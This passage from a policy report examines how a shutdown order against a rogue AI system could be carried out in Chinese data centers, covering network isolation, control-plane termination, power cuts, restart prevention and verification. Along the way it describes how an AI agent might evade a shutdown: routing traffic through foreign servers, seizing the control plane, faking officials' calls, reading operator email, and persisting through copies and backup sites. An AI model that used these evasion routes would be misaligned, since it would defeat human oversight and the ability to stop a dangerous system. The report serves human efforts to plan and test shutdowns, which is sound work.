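The number of organizations involved explains much of the difference. Three carriers controlled nearly all the connections out of Xinjiang, and each could close its own connections from its own equipment. The mining crackdown depended on thousands of people complying, many of whom made money every hour their machines ran. The chip order fell between the two because data-center developers are easy to identify, but officials left many of the decisions to local judgment and apparently did not publish the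 rules.

Motives also affected compliance. Miners wanted to disobey, and developers wanted Nvidia's chips because their software ran better on them. If an AI system were out of control, most operators would probably want to help, since the system could damage their own machines. Stopping the job could then go much better than the mining crackdown did. But an operator might not want to help if it didn't believe the warning or feared losing a large customer more than it feared the AI system.

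A capable AI agent could hide as the miners did, by sending its traffic through servers in other countries. If officials relied on network addresses to confirm that it had stopped, they could detect no activity while it was still running, just as the Cambridge researchers detected no mining in July 2021 while miners were still operating.

### What is different about AI computing

Large AI data centers are much easier to find than cryptocurrency mines. A miner can put a few hundred machines in a shed next to a hydropower station, while a big AI cluster needs special cooling, very fast internal links and a large power connection. China has only a few dozen of the largest clusters, so officials could keep a current phone number for each. But if an AI system copied itself to small data centers, finding it would be closer to the problem of finding miners.

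The hardware is also more expensive. In October 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China, more than four times the price elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. An owner who has borrowed money for such machines will resist leaving them idle for ten months. But the high price may also help the state enforce a shutdown, because few people can afford to buy replacements and set them up elsewhere, and an owner has more to lose if officials confiscate the machines.

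Cryptocurrency mining machines can only mine, so an inspector who found one running in 2021 knew that its owner was breaking the ban. An AI chip draws much the same power whether it is running a dangerous model or analyzing hospital scans. Officials could temporarily ban all use of a cluster and check its electricity meter for violations. To stop one job and let the others continue, they would have to inspect what the cluster was running or trust the operator.

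The biggest difference between the cryptocurrency mines in Sichuan and the carriers' data centers is that the data centers also serve other users. When Sichuan cut power to the mines, the miners lost money, but nobody lost access to a government office or a doctor. The carriers' data centers also host government clouds, and some local AI centers support transport systems. The Xinjiang cutoff, which left 7 million internet users without normal service, shows that China's leaders will accept severe disruption when they see a threat to political order. They might hesitate longer to shut down an AI system whose danger was still in dispute, especially if their own offices would be the first to lose service.

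## How would a shutdown order be carried out, step by step?

Once the right engineer has clear instructions, ending a computing job in a Chinese data center should take minutes. Most of the delay would come earlier, while officials worked out which job to stop and who could stop it. The job could also start again afterward, because operators set up their software to restart jobs that end unexpectedly.

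No Chinese agency appears to have published a full procedure for carrying out a shutdown order, so the likely steps must be inferred from data-center standards and from how such systems normally work. The carriers' local branches helped write several of these standards, so they give some idea of how the carriers run their own centers.

### Finding the job and its operator

The first clue would probably be the harm. Suppose a hospital in Shanghai finds that someone is breaking into its computers from an address on China Telecom's network. China Telecom can look up which customer or data center uses the address. The data center's operator can match the address to an account and then to a group of servers. Only the tenant renting the servers is likely to know what the program on them does.

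If the program sends its traffic through servers in another country, as bitcoin miners did in 2021, officials may never trace it to China Telecom. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), finding the hardware running a rogue AI system could be very difficult or impossible.

An operator can trace a job only if it keeps good records. The Sichuan Communications Society's *Implementation Specification for Computing Resource Scheduling in Intelligent Computing Center of Sichuan Province* (2025), which China Mobile's Sichuan branch helped write, calls for AI data centers to log how they schedule jobs, how each job runs and anything unusual. Beijing's economy and informatization bureau, with help from all three carriers' Beijing branches, has proposed similar rules in a draft, *Standards for Construction of Artificial Intelligence Computing Center*. Under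 the draft, operators should be able to see how much processor time and memory each training job uses. But the draft also allows customers to rent bare-metal servers, on which an operator may be able to see only that the machines are busy.

Finding the building should be easier. Under Beijing's draft, the identification code for computing resources includes the city, company and data center, and the management software records where each device is and whether it is on. Officials with access to this information could find the right room, but they would still need to know whom to call.

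Large data centers often have a control room. The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's *Code for Design of Data Centers* (2017) describes a command center from which staff monitor the systems, direct operations and hold emergency drills. At a small center, the only way to reach someone might be to call a contractor's cell phone.

### Delivering an order the engineer can trust

An engineer who is told by phone to shut down a customer needs to know that the caller is genuine. A false order would be an easy way to attack a government cloud, and an AI system that can imitate voices could make the call itself. The engineer could call back on a number agreed in advance or ask headquarters to confirm the order. If the AI system might be reading the operator's email, the order should be sent another way.

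The order also has to be specific. Many of the legal provisions that *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares across countries are aimed at "the AI system", but an engineer needs an account name, a job number or a list of servers. The engineer also needs to know the deadline, whether to save the data, and who may lift the order.

Even then, the engineer may not have the necessary permissions. Beijing's draft would require management platforms to check users' identities strictly and give them different permissions according to their role. The engineer on the night shift might therefore be able to restart a server but not delete a customer's job, in which case the center would need to reach a senior administrator quickly.

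### Three ways to stop the machines

The most precise method is to use the control plane. An administrator, possibly in another city, suspends the customer's account, ends the job and blocks new jobs on the customer's servers. Other customers should not notice. This method fails if the AI system has taken over the control plane, or if the customer has locked the operator out of a bare-metal server.

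Operators often have a second way to reach a server. Beijing's draft calls for an "out-of-band" management network, separate from the one that carries ordinary management traffic. Through it, an administrator can usually switch off a server whose software no longer responds. Operators should be familiar with remote switching, since the Sichuan standard calls for turning off idle machines automatically to save energy.

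Another method is to isolate the site from the network. A carrier can do this with its own equipment, as the carriers did in Xinjiang, without asking anyone in the building. Isolation keeps an AI agent from reaching more victims while officials look for the job running it, but the computers keep running. A connection is also easy to miss, because Beijing's draft recommends separate equipment for internet traffic and private lines, and a site may have a backup line from a second carrier. Closing every connection at once may also lock out an administrator trying to end the job remotely.

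Some centers could isolate a single tenant. *Cloud-based Intelligent Computing Center Ten-Thousand Card Cluster Innovation and Practice* describes a cluster of 18,432 AI chips that uses software to separate tenants on its high-speed internal network. The operator could probably use the same software to cut off one tenant.

Cutting the power works even if nobody trusts the software. Staff can switch off a server, a row of cabinets or a whole hall, but every customer on the affected circuits loses unsaved work. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centers. If both are in the same building, staff could unplug only the AI chips.

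The table compares the methods. The times are rough estimates, not test results.

| Method | Time after the order arrives | Precision | Damage to other users | Dependence on local staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Seconds to minutes | One job or customer | Little | Low, if an administrator can log in from elsewhere |
| Network isolation | Minutes, if the carrier knows every connection; computing continues | Usually a whole site, sometimes one tenant | Outside service stops for everyone on the closed connections | Low |
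| Power, switched off on site | Minutes to about an hour | A server, row or hall | Heavy where customers share circuits | High |
| Power, cut from the grid | From minutes to days, depending on backup power | Usually a whole building or campus | Heavy once the backup power runs out | Low for the cut itself, high for stopping the generators |

If the AI system is attacking others, officials would usually do best to isolate the tenant or site first, then end the job through the control plane, and switch off the power only if that fails. A dangerous training job with no outside connection doesn't need to be isolated first.

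### Why a grid cut may not stop the computers

Builders design large data centers to survive a power cut. The national code puts a center in grade A, the highest of three grades, if an interruption could cause major economic losses or serious disorder in public places. A carrier's center that hosts government services would probably qualify. In a grade A center, the computers must keep running after a serious equipment fault or a human error, such as a technician opening a switch by mistake. They would therefore also keep running if an official opened that switch on purpose.

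Guangdong's cloud computing association covers backup power for AI centers in its standard *Design Specification for Artificial Intelligent Data Center* (2025), which China Unicom's Guangdong branch proposed. Batteries should last at least 15 minutes in a grade A center and at least 7 in a grade B center. The backup supply, normally diesel generators, must be able to carry the center's maximum design load, and the center should store enough fuel to last until a delivery arrives.

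If the grid company cut off such a center, the batteries would take over at once and the generators would normally start within minutes. With regular fuel deliveries, the generators could run for days. To black out the center, staff would have to keep the generators from starting and switch off the battery systems. They would have to do both on every supply route, and a grade A center has at least two.

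American officials have relied on this kind of backup to help the grid. During a winter storm in January 2026, the energy secretary authorized grid operators to require data centers and other large users to start their backup generators, to leave more power for households, according to Fortune China (2026). Bloomberg's *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm* (2026) puts unused U.S. backup capacity at 35 gigawatts, though not all of it belongs to data centers. In May, another emergency order from the energy secretary let PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, direct the use of backup generation, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026). Chinese centers may have different equipment, but their standards call for the same kind of backup.

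A direct power supply, like Huadian's line near Hohhot, can make a grid cut even less effective. The Guangdong standard lets a center use local or renewable power as its main supply and the grid as its backup. Cutting the grid connection at such a center would remove only the backup.

The Guangdong standard also lets designers leave out backup power for equipment that can tolerate an interruption. A training cluster might qualify, because it can save its progress regularly and resume later. Some AI halls could therefore lose power as soon as the grid fails, while the government cloud next door stays on. Officials would need to know how the operator had wired each hall.

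### Checking that the job has stopped

The control plane should show that the job has ended and the chips are idle. If the AI system might have tampered with the control plane, officials need evidence from outside it, such as readings from a power meter.

To detect a small job, the meter has to be close to the servers. A job on 64 chips uses about eight servers, which draw roughly 80 kilowatts. On a 100-megawatt campus, that is less than a tenth of 1% of the load, too little to notice on the main meter, but it should be obvious on the meter for that row of cabinets. The Guangdong standard recommends metering individual circuits in the cabinets that distribute power to the servers, and calls for a connection that lets staff read the meters remotely. The operator normally holds these readings, so officials would have to ask for them or send an inspector.

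Grid readings are useful for checking a whole data center only if officials also know how much power its generators and any direct lines are supplying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests thermal imaging as another possible check, and suggests cameras or inspections if staff have unplugged only some of the chips.

Even a good power reading covers only one place. It can show that the servers in Hohhot have stopped, but it can't rule out a copy of the AI system in Wuhu. The hospital in Shanghai could help by reporting whether the attack had ended.

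### Keeping it stopped

Operators want their software to get stopped jobs running again. In the Sichuan standard, the scheduling system has two levels, one that divides work among clusters and regions and one that runs jobs locally. The system must be able to restart failed jobs and move them to other machines. If the same system manages two sites, a sudden power cut at one could therefore cause it to restart a dangerous job at the other.

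The standard names Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing applications, as the core scheduling software. Kubernetes normally keeps a record of what should be running and replaces any part that stops. To stop a job permanently, an administrator must end the running program and also delete or change that record. The safest time to do this is before anyone cuts the power.

Another problem is that an interrupted training job can resume from its last saved point. Beijing's draft requires storage systems to support this, and the builders of the 18,432-chip cluster say they halved the time it takes. Staff should lock the saved files rather than delete them, because investigators may need them.

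Then the operator has to revoke the customer's passwords and digital keys, keep the servers out of use until someone has examined them, and search for other copies of the model. It also has to warn the platforms and resellers through which the customer might rent more machines. The customer may have a copy on its own computers, where the operator can't reach it. Officials would need the customer's help to find that copy, or would have to search its offices.

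Some organizations also pay for a second data center that takes over when the first one fails. If the tenant has one, its staff may start it in good faith when the first site goes down, unless someone tells them about the order.

### Four cases

The table shows who would probably have to act at each step in four common arrangements. It is inferred from the ownership and contracts described in public sources, since no Chinese operator appears to have published such a division of tasks.

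| Step | Cluster a carrier built and runs | Leased servers in a carrier cloud | City-owned center run by a contractor | Private tenant's cluster in a carrier building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the job | Carrier (likely delay) | Carrier | Contractor | Tenant (likely delay) |
| Find the site and operator | Carrier | Carrier and leasing company (likely delay) | City's company | Carrier |
| Deliver the order | Carrier's headquarters | Carrier, then possibly the leasing company | City's company, then the contractor (likely delay) | Officials, to both tenant and carrier |
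| Stop the job | Carrier's administrator | Carrier's administrator, or the leasing company's for a whole server | Contractor's administrator | Tenant, or the carrier by cutting power |
| Confirm | Carrier | Carrier and whoever runs the building | Contractor, with readings from the building | Carrier, from power readings |
| Prevent a restart | Carrier | Carrier and leasing company | Contractor | Tenant |

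The carrier's own cluster is the easiest case. One AI data center in Guizhou probably belongs to this group. The team that built it told Huanqiu that the center had grown from 2 PFLOPS to more than 10,000, that the team had also brought the Xirang scheduling platform to Guizhou, and that direct lines now link the province to 24 cities. Xirang is China Telecom's platform, so China Telecom probably runs the center. If it does, its administrators could end a job and keep Xirang from placing it elsewhere. The delay would come earlier, while they worked out which customer's job was causing the harm or waited for headquarters to approve stopping it.

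Less is documented about leased servers. China Mobile includes rented machines in its capacity, and Hongjing sublets servers that it rents, but neither has published who holds the administrator passwords. The carrier could probably stop a customer's job in the usual way. But if the AI system had gained control of a server beneath the carrier's cloud software, the carrier might have to find the company it leases from, which might have to call a contractor. If the machines are also in someone else's building, the carrier can't simply send an electrician to cut the power.

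Private companies are well documented as helping to run some local centers and supplying software for managing them, but there is little documentation of how they handle emergency calls. If a contractor helps run a city-owned center, the city would normally call its own company, whose manager would call the contractor. If the contractor's engineer is off duty or wants a written order, the process stops there. The city could reduce delays by putting the contractor's duty number and a response time in the contract. It could also keep its own emergency administrator account, though this would give an attacker one more account to steal.

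A private tenant in a carrier's building that cooperates can stop its own job faster than anyone else can. If the tenant refuses, or its engineers can no longer log in, the carrier can cut off the tenant's whole cluster but usually can't stop just the one job. The carrier should know which cabinets the tenant rents, so it could leave other tenants running. If a cabinet has two power feeds, staff would have to cut both. A carrier manager would probably hesitate to do this, because the tenant might have thousands of customers of its own and the manager would have only the officials' word that one of the tenant's jobs was dangerous.

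### One job at several sites

All four cases are harder if the job runs at more than one site. Companies usually split training across sites because a very large model may need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which are hard to house and power in one place. Purple Mountain Laboratories, the state-backed institute in Nanjing where Liu Yunjie is chief scientist, gives this reason in its 2025 white paper on such training, *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*.

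Liu's figure of 98% efficiency across 2,000 kilometers suggests that distance may soon matter little, but it is unclear who ran the sites in that test or how many chips they used. In *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), a team from China Telecom and Huawei, report training a model on 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 kilometers apart. They held the performance loss from the long connection to 3%. Surprisingly, Liu's sites lost less at almost 17 times the distance. The two tests may have measured efficiency differently, or Liu's job may have needed to exchange less data.

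The team used about a tenth as many chips as CAICT considers necessary to train a large general-purpose model from scratch. This fits CAICT's view that such training is still at the trial stage. But jobs spread over distant provinces could become common if the government builds the network Liu wants.

How easily officials could stop such a job depends on how it divides the work. Some jobs give each site a complete copy of the model, which the site trains on different data, regularly comparing results with the other sites. If an operator in Guizhou stops its half, the operator in Ningxia still has a complete model and can continue more slowly. Other jobs give each site only some of the model's layers, so stopping either site halts the training, although the tenant may be able to restart elsewhere from saved files.

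Officials could also disrupt the connection between the sites. Liu writes that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% cuts it almost to zero, according to Ginger River's translation. A carrier could therefore cripple a training job shared between sites by slowing one line, without touching a server. Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues built a system that adjusts traffic for particular users and servers, so a carrier with similar tools might be able to slow the job without affecting others on the line. The job could still continue at one site if that site had a complete copy.

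If the sites have different operators, the customer may use a different account name at each, so officials would have to match the records before giving both operators the same deadline. If officials reached only one operator, the software might treat the loss of that site as a fault and keep running on the remaining machines.

Finished models are harder to stop this way. Copies that answer users or act as agents don't need to exchange results, so stopping one doesn't affect the others. Officials would have to find every copy, and the connection between the sites wouldn't help.

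### Drills and response times

Public sources give no sign that a Chinese operator has practiced stopping an AI job on government orders, and no target for how long it should take. Beijing's draft contains no emergency stop, drill or response time. The Sichuan standard has no emergency-stop procedure either, although it covers recovery from failures in some detail. Standards normally include response times for other hazards. For example, the Guangdong standard sets a five-second limit for a liquid-cooling system to close its shutoff valve.

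TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued an emergency guide for AI services in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks them partly by how important the service is and how much the business loses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide also covers management measures and technical methods for responding, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). These could include taking a model offline, but it is unclear whether the guide sets a deadline. The guide is aimed at generative AI services, whose providers often rent their servers from someone else.

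Chinese researchers who study the security of AI computing seem to have priorities other than an emergency stop. *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five main challenges: supply chains, hardware, software, energy and cybersecurity. An emergency stop could fall under cybersecurity, but the paper doesn't list it separately.

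The nearest comparable exercise is RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, in which participants played senior officials advising the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. This supports the idea that identifying the job would take longest, but the participants only discussed policy and did not have to call a data center or switch off a server.

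Chinese operators may practice shutdowns even though there is no public evidence of it. Carriers have good reason to keep drills at critical sites secret, and staff may learn many of the same skills from routine maintenance, when they move customers to other machines and switch equipment off. A carrier is more likely to have practiced a shutdown than a city-owned center is, because a secret drill would be easier to arrange at three carriers than at hundreds of local centers, whose contractors would all need instructions.

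A useful test of the whole shutdown sequence would start in the middle of the night with a suspicious network address and measure how long it took for the right servers' power use to fall. Staff would then have to watch for several days to see whether the job started again somewhere else. Maintenance and ordinary disaster drills would not test all of this, because maintenance staff know in advance which machines to switch off, and a disaster drill succeeds when the service comes back.
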